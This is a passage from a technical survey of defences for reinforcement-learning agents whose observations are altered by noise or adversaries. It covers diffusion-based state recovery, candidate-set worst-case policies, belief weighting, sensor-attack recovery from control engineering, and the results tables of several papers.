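Here $h_{t-1}$ contains four true states, and $\tilde h_{m-1}$ uses the model's estimates in place of true states from step $t$ onwards. With $M = 6$, the second term uses three true states and one estimate, the third uses two of each, and the last two use only estimates. The training target is always the noise that separates the altered state from the true one, so the network learns to recover the true state from an inaccurate history.

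To save time, the estimates in the loss are computed with the single-correction formula above instead of ten steps and 50 samples, so the errors in training are similar but not identical to those in use. The recordings also fix the actions and true states, so if a poor estimate would have made the agent stumble, the training data doesn't include it. This method targets errors that pass from one recovery to the next, not those that reach later steps through the agent's actions.

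### What the longer training stretches changed

Yang and Xu compared different values of $M$ on recordings of an expert agent controlling Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot. They chose this case because errors accumulated more easily than in their other tests. With $M = 1$, which is ordinary diffusion training, errors accumulated severely, and further training made this worse. Larger values improved the results, which stayed almost the same from $M = 6$ onwards. The model's input includes four past states, and $M = 5$ is the smallest value at which all four are estimates in some training examples. This may explain why the gains levelled off around that value.

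One of their demonstrations separates errors that grow through the agent's bad actions from errors that grow through the predictor's reuse of its own estimates. They ran predictors trained with $M = 1$ and $M = 6$ on the same noisy observations, while the agent acted only on the $M = 6$ estimates. The $M = 1$ predictor still drifted far from the true states. Its estimates had no influence on the agent, so the drift must have come from reusing them. The $M = 6$ predictor also made errors at some steps, but they did not ruin later estimates. The demonstration shows only one stretch of a run, but it isolates the effect more clearly than the cart-pole experiment by Villanueva and colleagues.

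The value of $M$ that worked best varied. Yang and Xu used 6 for Hopper, 4 for Walker2d and 2 for HalfCheetah.

### Results with random noise

The main tests added independent random noise to every number in every observation. Yang and Xu used the predictor with five kinds of agent, including Diffusion QL, whose policy is itself a diffusion model. The next table gives Diffusion QL's scores under noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Expert" recordings come from a fully trained agent, and "medium-replay" recordings contain the varied experience of an agent still learning. The last column is calculated from the scores.

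| Task and recordings | No noise | Noise, undefended | Noise, with predictor | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 3.3 | 39.8 | 41% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 47.7 | 30.1 | 45.6 | 88% |
| Hopper, expert | 104.9 | 24.0 | 56.1 | 40% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 95.7 | 25.9 | 85.9 | 86% |
| Walker2d, expert | 109.6 | 93.3 | 109.1 | 97% |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 93.1 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 99% |

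The predictor recovered most of the loss in four of the six cases. In the other two, with expert recordings of HalfCheetah and Hopper, the agent still lost about half its score. Halving the noise raised the defended score from 39.8 to 75.2 on HalfCheetah and from 56.1 to 84.8 on Hopper.

Yang and Xu also hid one to five numbers in each observation after the first step. The predictor filled them in with the same diffusion model, using 100 diffusion steps instead of ten. Agents trained on medium-replay recordings lost little of their score. This is easier than recovering from an attack in one respect, because the predictor has the exact values of the remaining numbers and a list of the missing ones.

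### When recovery lowered the score

The main results include 150 comparisons of an agent with and without the predictor under some kind of alteration. The predictor lowered the average score in nine of them, six of which involved RORL, an agent already trained to act similarly on similar observations. Such an agent has less to gain from cleaned observations, but it still acts on any errors the predictor adds.

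Most of the nine losses were small. The largest came with expert recordings of Hopper, when the attacker tried to make the agent choose actions of low estimated value. With the predictor, RORL's score fell from 79.8 to 59.4 and Diffusion QL's fell from 66.7 to 59.2. The standard deviations ranged from 22 to 34 points, so the second difference in particular could be due to chance.

### How strong the attacks were

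Besides random noise, Yang and Xu tested two deliberate attacks. At each step, the attacker generates 20 random alterations within the budget and uses either the one that changes the agent's action most or the one that leads to the lowest estimated value, depending on the attack. Against a defended agent, the attacker accounts for the defence by passing all 20 through the predictor before comparing the results.

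But 20 random alterations are a weak search. If alterations have a roughly linear effect on the action, the most harmful one shifts every number in the observation by the full amount, each in the right direction. A Hopper observation has 11 numbers, so there are 2,048 possible combinations of directions. HalfCheetah and Walker2d observations have 17 numbers, which gives 131,072 combinations. If all the numbers matter equally, the best of 20 random alterations has roughly a third of the largest possible effect.

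The scores suggest that the low-value attack is weak. In 8 of 30 cases, undefended agents scored higher under it than under random noise with the same limit, whereas a competent attacker should do at least as much damage as random noise. The attacker also chooses each alteration for its immediate effect rather than planning a sequence to gradually corrupt the predictor's record. The results are good evidence that the predictor handles sensor noise, but much weaker evidence that it could withstand a capable adaptive attacker.

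### Cleaning every observation

The predictor has no detector and processes every observation in the same way. There is therefore no threshold to set, and small alterations can't bypass recovery by staying below one. A poor estimate also can't cause the defence to reject clean observations one after another, because every observation has some influence on the next estimate.

In exchange, the agent always acts on estimates, even when nobody is attacking. Yang and Xu's main results leave out the defended agents' scores without noise, so they don't show how much this reduces performance. A clean observation never fully replaces the stored estimate, so the whole episode is like one long run of attacks for the predictor. This is why training on its own outputs matters so much here. Their derivation assumes that the first state is known exactly, but an attack could begin at the first step. The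 effect of a wrong first state should fade if each new observation has enough weight. In the earlier example with a weight of 36%, it would shrink by about 23% per step.

Cleaning observations also takes time. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, whose defence for image-based agents includes a diffusion model, reports that good protection requires a minimum number of diffusion steps, and that further steps slow the agent down without improving its return.

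### Alterations that don't average out

Independent noise is easier to remove than a constant shift because it pushes the observations in different directions at different steps, while a constant shift always pushes them the same way. In the example with a weight of 36%, the recovery model reduces random noise of 0.05 to a typical error of 0.03, but a constant shift of 0.05 leads to an error of about 0.078.

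Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, studied shifts of this kind, such as a robot's sensor that stays miscalibrated until someone adjusts it. Each episode has an unknown offset $b$, so the agent observes $s_t + b$. Their method, FORL, uses the fact that a constant offset disappears when the previous observation is subtracted from the current one:

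$$o_t - o_{t-1} = (s_t + b) - (s_{t-1} + b) = s_t - s_{t-1}$$

A diffusion model takes a series of these differences and the agent's actions, and generates states that could have produced them. If an agent in a maze moves north three times and then stops moving, it is probably three steps north of where it started and next to a wall. Several places in the maze may fit, so the model produces several candidates. A separate forecasting model predicts the offset from the offsets in past episodes. For each number in the state, FORL then uses the forecast value closest to any of the candidates.

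The table gives average scores over five series of offsets, which come from real-world data. The agent is Diffusion QL throughout.

| Task | No correction | Forecast alone | Forecast with DMBP | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, medium | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
| Maze, large | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
| Ant in a small maze | 16.1 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 75.1 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 48.7 |
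| Ant in a large maze | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 |
| Kitchen robot | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |

Adding Yang and Xu's predictor to the forecast lowered the average score in four of the six tasks. The predictor had trained on independent noise, which is probably why it often failed to remove a lasting offset. FORL had the highest average score in all six tasks, though its scores were still low in several.

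FORL's diffusion model also avoids one source of error accumulation because its inputs are differences between received observations rather than its own earlier estimates. It still improved scores when the offset changed every 50 steps within an episode. However, if an attacker changed the offset at every step, the differences would contain those changes too. Ada and colleagues list the restriction to additive offsets as a limitation, and they did not test against a deliberate attacker.

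*Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) presents CaDiff, another method for observations that are both noisy and incomplete. In the experiments, simulated robots received either positions or velocities, but not both, and random noise was added to observations and rewards. CaDiff treats an incoming observation as data that has already gone through some of the noising steps, and removes more noise than it adds in training. It also learns to represent situations as similar if they lead to similar rewards and next states.

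On all six tasks, CaDiff's return was at least 29% higher than DMBP's and at least 14% higher than that of an ordinary agent with no denoising. If these are the smallest gains on any task, DMBP must have scored at least about 12% below the ordinary agent on one or more tasks. DMBP was designed for complete observations, so this was a difficult test for it. When the noise scale rose from 0.1 to 0.5, CaDiff's best return fell from 214 to 24 for Hopper but stayed near 790 for a four-legged robot that observed only positions.

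Training was also slow. On a high-end graphics card, an average training update took about 25 milliseconds for the ordinary agent, 87 for DMBP and 210 for CaDiff. These times include learning, so they give an idea of the extra computation but don't show how long cleaning one observation takes.

### Recording more than normal running

A recovery model that has learned to handle its own errors can still fail if the agent reaches a state unlike any in the recordings. Designers can prepare for this by collecting more varied data, for example by having the agent take some random actions, as Lin et al. and Villanueva et al. did.

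Yang and Xu's results suggest that a predictor benefits from more varied training recordings. With noise of 0.10, the predictor recovered about 40% of the loss for HalfCheetah and Hopper with expert recordings, but more than 85% with medium-replay recordings. However, the agents had trained on the same recordings as the predictor, so the difference could also arise because the medium-replay agents were less sensitive to noise.

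In a simulator, designers could also record the defended agent acting on its own estimates, along with the true state, which the simulator supplies at every step. This would add the examples that Yang and Xu's training leaves out, where a bad estimate has already led to a bad action. Designers would need to update the recordings as the recovery model improved, because a better model takes the agent to different states.

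### Restarting from a value the defence can trust

An occasional accurate reading limits the damage more reliably than training does, however good the training is. Engineers who protect cars, drones and other computer-controlled machines from sensor attacks have worked on this problem for years, and some of their methods would suit a reinforcement-learning agent.

One defence keeps a short history of stored states, or checkpoints. A detector may need several steps to notice an attack, so the most recent checkpoints may already be wrong. The defence can go back to a checkpoint from before the attack and use a model to estimate the current state from the actions recorded since then.

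Suppose an attacker shifts four observations by 0.2 before the detector flags the fifth. With $L = 1.2$ and a one-step error of 0.01, a prediction from the last stored value could be wrong by up to $1.2 \times 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.25$. Predicting five steps forward from the last clean value would give an error of at most 0.074. If the shift had been 0.04, the last stored value would have been the better starting point, with an error of at most 0.058. Going back therefore helps most against large shifts that are detected late. The defence also has to estimate when the attack began, and if it doesn't go back far enough, it still starts from an altered value.

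A machine with several sensors may not have to replace its whole observation. In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) built a software backup for each physical sensor that uses a model of the vehicle to predict what the sensor should measure. During an attack, the backup replaces only the affected sensor. They tested this against various attacks on six robotic vehicles. Readings that remain accurate can help correct the backup's estimates. For instance, a drone with a false position signal can still use its rotation sensors, although small errors in its estimated speed will gradually make its estimated position worse.

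As with detection, this requires a source that the attacker can't alter. Otherwise, the attacker could wait and supply a false value at the restart.

### Limiting the time on recovered values

The defence can limit how many consecutive recovered values the agent may use when no trusted reading arrives. Once the agent reaches that limit, a fallback takes over, such as a simple controller that stops a vehicle.

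The error bound from the previous section gives one way to choose the limit. If the agent can tolerate an error of 0.1 and the one-step error is 0.01, the limit is ten steps when $L = 1$ and six when $L = 1.2$. When $L = 0.9$, the error never exceeds 0.1, so no limit is needed. These are worst-case figures, so a designer with good measurements of the actual errors might allow more steps.

Detection, recovery and the fallback must all finish before the machine could reach a dangerous state. A car that has to brake before an obstacle, for example, must start braking while its estimated position is still accurate enough to show where the obstacle is. A slow but accurate detector can therefore be worse than a faster one that makes more mistakes.

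Some tasks have no safe fallback. A car can stop, but a cart-pole agent has no action that keeps the pole upright without knowing its angle. In the earlier example, the pole could fall after about 50 steps on estimates alone, which is one second. An attacker could also trigger the fallback on purpose, for example by altering ten observations to stop a delivery robot that halts after ten are flagged.

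Vehicle designers can combine these measures with a hardened policy, which could tolerate a larger recovery error, so the agent could continue for longer before the fallback took over. *Crash, Fail-safe, or Recover*, by Dash and Pattabiraman, compares software sensors with other methods, including adversarial training, for vehicles with traditional controllers and for those that use deep reinforcement learning.

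## Acting when the true state cannot be determined

The recovery models described so far return a single estimate of the true observation. Sometimes everything the agent has received fits two different states equally well, and more training cannot help a model pick the right one.

### Two states that look the same

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where a trolley blocks one of two corridors. The robot's reward is 10 for taking the open corridor, −20 for hitting the trolley, and 0 for waiting for help. An attacker can make the robot's camera show the trolley on either side, and always makes it appear on the right.

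The recovery model receives the same input wherever the trolley is, so it returns the same replacement. If the replacement shows the trolley on the right, the robot turns left, which is correct if the trolley is on the right but brings a penalty of 20 if it is on the left. A replacement that shows the trolley on the left only swaps the two outcomes.

| Action | Trolley on the right | Trolley on the left | Worst case |
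|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| Turn right | −20 | 10 | −20 |
| Choose a corridor at random | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing a corridor at random has a better worst case than always choosing the same one. Zhang and colleagues proved that random choice can also help in their state-adversarial model. In some environments, every deterministic memoryless policy does worse than a certain random policy from at least one state, whereas without an attacker some deterministic policy always does at least as well from every state.

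Waiting has the best worst case, but it isn't the best action in either state. An agent that acts on a single replacement, using a policy that is optimal for true states, therefore never waits here, whichever replacement it receives. To choose waiting, the agent has to consider both states at once.

An attacker with a small budget can create the same problem for states that lie close together. If two states differ by no more than $2\epsilon$ in every coordinate, the attacker can show the point halfway between them in both cases. With a budget of 0.05, a pole leaning 0.04 radians to the left and one leaning 0.04 radians to the right can both appear upright. Any single replacement for the observed angle is then wrong by at least 0.04 radians in one of the two cases.

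### What can break the tie

The cart-pole agent can often use its record of the past and its knowledge of how the pole moves to tell these two states apart. The robot could similarly use an earlier picture of the junction, as long as the attacker hadn't altered that picture and nobody had moved the trolley since.

A sensor that the attacker can't reach would also work, even a very crude one. A pressure mat in one corridor would be enough for the robot, because the mat only has to distinguish between the two remaining possibilities.

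Control engineers have worked out how many sensors an attacker can control before exact recovery becomes impossible. The main result comes from *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012). The paper considers a system that follows known linear equations and has $p$ sensors, and an attacker who can make a fixed set of at most $q$ sensors report anything. Exact recovery is possible if and only if every pair of different states would produce different readings over time at more than $2q$ sensors.

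Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, state the condition differently: the readings must still determine the state after any $2q$ sensors are removed. Their proof uses the same kind of tie as the junction. Suppose states $A$ and $B$ produce different readings at only $2q$ sensors. When the true state is $A$, the attacker makes half of these sensors report what they would in $B$. When it is $B$, the attacker makes the other half report what they would in $A$. The readings are then the same in both cases.

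Recovery is impossible once the attacker controls half the sensors or more. Almost all linear systems can tolerate attacks on any number below half, but some tolerate fewer. For example, five sensors that each measure a cart's position can tolerate two under attack. With three position sensors and two speed sensors, the limit is one, because removing four sensors could leave only a speed sensor, which isn't enough to determine the cart's position.

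Checking the condition can take a lot of computing. With 20 sensors, five of them under attack, there are 184,756 ways to remove ten. The guarantee of exact recovery also requires noise-free readings, as *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) points out.

Most attacks on reinforcement-learning agents fall outside this guarantee because they can alter every number in the observation. In cart-pole, this means controlling all four sensors. The attack budget limits which true states could lie behind the observation, but it can't make exact recovery possible.

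### Narrowing the candidates

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, by Sun and Zheng, builds a defence on that limit. The agent keeps a set $M_t$ of candidates for the true state and chooses the action with the best worst case over the set:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \min_{s \in M_t} Q(s,a)$$

At the junction, both positions of the trolley would be candidates, and the robot would wait.

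At first, the set contains every state within the budget $\epsilon$ of the observation. After each action, the agent works out which states it could have reached from the current candidates, then keeps those that lie within $\epsilon$ of the next observation:

$$M_{t+1} = \{s' : p(s' \mid s,a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M_t\} \cap B_\epsilon(o_{t+1})$$

where $B_\epsilon(o)$ is the set of states within $\epsilon$ of $o$. Suppose a robot moves one cell to the right at every step, and the attacker can shift its reported position by up to two cells.

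| Step | True cell | Reported cell | Within two cells of the report | Reachable | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 3–7 | – | 3–7 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 6–10 | 4–8 | 6–8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3–7 | 7–9 | 7 |

The agent could determine its position because the attacker shifted the report first one way and then the other. If every report were two cells too far to the right, the agent would keep five candidates indefinitely.

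The true state stays in the set of candidate states if the budget and the model of the environment are correct. The set can't keep growing during a run of attacks, since every candidate must lie within $\epsilon$ of the latest observation. But a candidate can still be up to $2\epsilon$ from the true state, so the agent may guard against a state that is further from the true one than the altered observation is.

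Sun and Zheng also apply the worst-case rule during training, under simulated attacks, so the agent learns action values that suit its cautious behaviour. They prove that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the budget if rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly between states. But the bound is too loose to predict the loss in practice, because it grows with the number of states and with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million when $\gamma = 0.99$.

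### Candidates for large tasks

Computing the exact set is impractical when the state consists of many continuous numbers. For such tasks, Sun and Zheng use a recurrent network that keeps many weighted guesses about the hidden state, called particles. Each particle produces one candidate. The network learns from recorded episodes in which a random agent faces random attacks.

For agents that receive images, the defence instead uses a diffusion model trained on genuine frames. An attacker who adds small changes to every pixel usually produces an image that the game could never display, so the model can remove much of the alteration. The defence adds a little noise to the altered image and cleans it several times, and the different results become the candidates. This version doesn't build its candidates from the previous set, so an error in one set can't pass directly to the next.

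The table shows average scores over ten episodes, first without an attack and then under PA-AD, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The Gridworld task takes place in a continuous space, where the agent looks for gold and must avoid a bomb. The attack budget was 0.5 in Gridworld and about 0.06 in the two Atari games. SA-DQN is Zhang and colleagues' hardened policy, and WocaR-DQN trains on an estimate of the worst-case reward.

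| Agent | Gridworld | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 157 / −36 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 |
| SA-DQN | 21 / −68 | 21.0 / −20.0 | 30.0 / 0.0 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 / −63 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 31.2 / 21.6 |
| Candidates from particles | 163 / 177 | – | – |
| Candidates from diffusion | – | 19.9 / 19.3 | 28.8 / 28.8 |
| Candidates from a faster diffusion model | – | 20.8 / 18.2 | 31.2 / 28.9 |

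The candidate-based agents kept most or all of their score under an attack budget at which the hardened policies failed. WocaR-DQN's score of 21.6 in Freeway is less impressive than it looks, because the agent always moved forward whatever it observed. With a budget of 1/255 (about 0.004), SA-DQN kept its full 21 points in Pong, slightly more than either diffusion version.

Sun and Zheng also tested the two parts of the defence separately. In Gridworld, under an attack that searches for low-value actions, the worst-case rule alone scored −71 and a single estimate from the particle network scored 46. Together they scored 176. In Pong, under PA-AD, a single estimate from the diffusion model scored 18.8, nearly as high as the full method's 19.3. With standard deviations of 1.6 and 0.8 over ten episodes, that difference could easily be chance. The evidence that the worst-case rule improves on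 recovery alone therefore comes from Gridworld, where an altered observation usually still looks like a valid state.

An agent was expected to need both history and diffusion only against an attacker who changes the meaning of an image as well as its pixels. In November 2025, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reported that defences designed for small alterations had looked strong because earlier attacks barely changed what an image meant. According to the paper, these defences failed against attacks that could change the meaning more.

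### Weighing candidates by belief

The worst-case rule gives an unlikely candidate as much influence as a likely one. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, argue that this makes agents too conservative, especially when attacks are weak or absent. They instead assign each candidate a probability $b(s)$, which they call a belief.

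The adversarial counterfactual error is the value the agent would get if the observation were true and nobody attacked, minus its value under attack given its belief. Belaire and colleagues can't compute this directly without a model of the environment, so they train on an approximation that adds up the differences in reward:

$$\delta(o,b) = R(o,a) - \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(o',b')]$$

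The agent learns to maximise its ordinary reward minus $\lambda$ times this error. A larger $\lambda$ makes it trust the observation less.

The stronger method, A3B, bases the belief on what an attacker would choose to do. To score each candidate state, it measures how much showing $o$ instead of that state changes the agent's action probabilities, then divides this by the largest change an attacker could have caused from that state. A state is a less likely explanation for $o$ if the attacker could have done much more damage from it by showing something else. The belief in each candidate is proportional to $e$ raised to its score.

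At the junction, the camera shows the trolley on the right. If the trolley really is there, nothing has changed and the score is 0. If it is on the left, the attacker has used the most disruptive alteration available, and the score is 1. The beliefs are about 27% for the right and 73% for the left. For this single decision, the training objective gives:

| Action | Adjusted reward, $\lambda = 0.2$ | Adjusted reward, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
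|---|---|---|
| Turn left, as the camera suggests | 5.6 | −1.0 |
| Turn right | −15.6 | −9.0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The robot follows the camera when $\lambda$ is 0.2 and waits when $\lambda$ is 0.5. The worst-case rule would make the robot wait in both cases.

These beliefs aren't ordinary probabilities, because they don't account for how common each state is and always give the lowest score to the observation being genuine, as if an attack were certain. Since the scores normally lie between 0 and 1, the formula can give one candidate at most about 2.7 times the weight of another, so it can't rule any of them out.

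The next table shows average returns on simulated robots without an attack and under PA-AD. WocaR represents the worst-case approach.

| Robot | Ordinary training (PPO) | WocaR | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4128 / 167 | 3136 / 2387 | 3766 / 2580 |
| Walker2d | 5002 / 427 | 4594 / 3895 | 5341 / 4931 |
| HalfCheetah | 5794 / −388 | 5220 / 4148 | 5538 / 4478 |
| Ant | 5620 / −121 | 5421 / 2779 | 5580 / 3205 |

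A3B had a higher return than WocaR in all eight comparisons. Without an attack, A3B's return ranged from 9% below that of ordinary training to 7% above it, while WocaR's was 4% to 24% below. The two methods differ in other ways besides how they weigh candidates, so belief weighting may not explain the whole difference. Under attack, A3B still lost 43% of its return on Ant.

A competing method called Protected did better than A3B under PA-AD on three of the four robots. It learns a set of policies in advance, then adjusts how it mixes them over hundreds of episodes under attack. Belaire and colleagues consider this impractical for tasks such as driving, where the agent might crash before it adapts.

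The main version of A3B acts on the current observation alone. It uses beliefs to train the policy but doesn't keep a record of candidate states during an episode, so it can't carry a recovery error from one step to the next. Without that record, it also can't use earlier steps to choose between equally plausible states.

### How much memory can help

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (September 2026), by Kaplowitz and colleagues, calculates the best an agent could do using its whole history. In one of their examples, an attacker can make two states look alike, and the best action in one is the worst in the other. The attacker can't disguise a third state, which always leads to the first. An agent that remembers just having been in the third state therefore knows it is now in the first, whatever it observes, but a memoryless agent can't use this information.

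The attacker can use memory too, and the agent can be worse off when both have it than when neither does. In a small game with four states and two decisions, the agent's expected reward is 0.25 when neither side has memory and 0 when both do.

Kaplowitz and colleagues also prove that even with memory, the agent may have no policy that is best from every starting state. They therefore fix the probabilities of the starting states and look for an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies for the agent and the attacker where neither can gain more than a small tolerance by changing only its own. The agent's strategy is then close to the best possible against an attacker who knows it.

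To find the equilibrium, the method splits each step into two. The attacker first chooses an observation while the agent does nothing, and then the agent acts while the attacker does nothing. This turns the problem into a type of game that an existing solver can handle. The solver keeps lower and upper bounds on the game's value and narrows the gap between them.

They tested it on Freeway over 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames. In the standard game, the agent could play optimally without observing anything, so no observation attack could hurt it. They therefore started the game from one of two equally likely positions that the attacker could make look alike.

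| Freeway, 12 decisions | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.857 |
| Attacker and agent both have memory | 0.817 |
| Neither has memory | 0.759 |

In this case, giving both sides memory removed about 59% of the loss the attacker caused. Solving the game took only two seconds because many of its histories were equivalent.

Other games are much harder to solve. The largest random game had ten decisions, four actions at each and 3.1 million states, and solving it took about 37 minutes on one laptop core. Every two more decisions multiplied the time by 20 to 30. At that rate, a random game with 20 decisions would take more than 200 years, and a full cart-pole episode has 500 decisions. The method is therefore more useful for measuring how well simpler defences do on small problems than for running an agent.

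### The price of caution

At the junction, an agent that always waits gives up a reward of 10 whenever the camera is right. Trusting the camera earns $10 - 30q$ on average if the picture is false with probability $q$, so waiting is better only if more than a third of the pictures are false. Belaire and colleagues point out that equilibrium strategies have a similar drawback because they assume that an attacker is always present.

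In Sun and Zheng's experiments on Freeway without an attack, the ordinary agent scored 34.0 and the two diffusion versions scored 28.8 and 31.2, which is 15% and 8% lower. Some of this loss may come from the purified images rather than the worst-case rule. A detector could reduce the loss by making the agent cautious only after it flags an attack, but false alarms would still make the agent cautious unnecessarily.

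### When the true state drops out of the set

The worst-case rule protects the agent only if the true state is among the candidates. Suppose the attacker of the robot on the line can now shift a report by three cells, while the defence still assumes two. At step 1, the robot is in cell 6 and the report is 9. The agent keeps cells 7 and 8, the only reachable cells within two of the report, and discards cell 6.

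The attacker then stops. At step 2, the robot is in cell 7 and receives an accurate report, but the only reachable candidates are 8 and 9. Both are within two cells of the report, so the agent keeps them. At step 3, the robot is in cell 8 and the candidates are 9 and 10. The error stays the same size however many accurate reports follow.

A shift of five cells would do less lasting harm. No reachable cell would be close enough to the reported one, so the set of possible cells would be empty. The agent could tell from this that one of the defence's assumptions was wrong, and start again from the current observation.

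The set can also exclude the true state if the model of the environment is wrong, or if the agent only approximates the set. The particle network is at risk because it learned from random attacks, and a planned sequence of alterations might lead all its particles away from the true state. Sun and Zheng leave open how to build a strong attacker that manipulates the candidates in this way.

One protection is to allow for more possibilities than the model predicts. If the agent on the line assumed that its wheels might slip and leave it in place, cells 7, 8 and 9 would all be reachable at step 2, and the accurate report would bring the true cell back into the candidate set. By step 3, the agent would have four candidates instead of two, so it would have to be more cautious.
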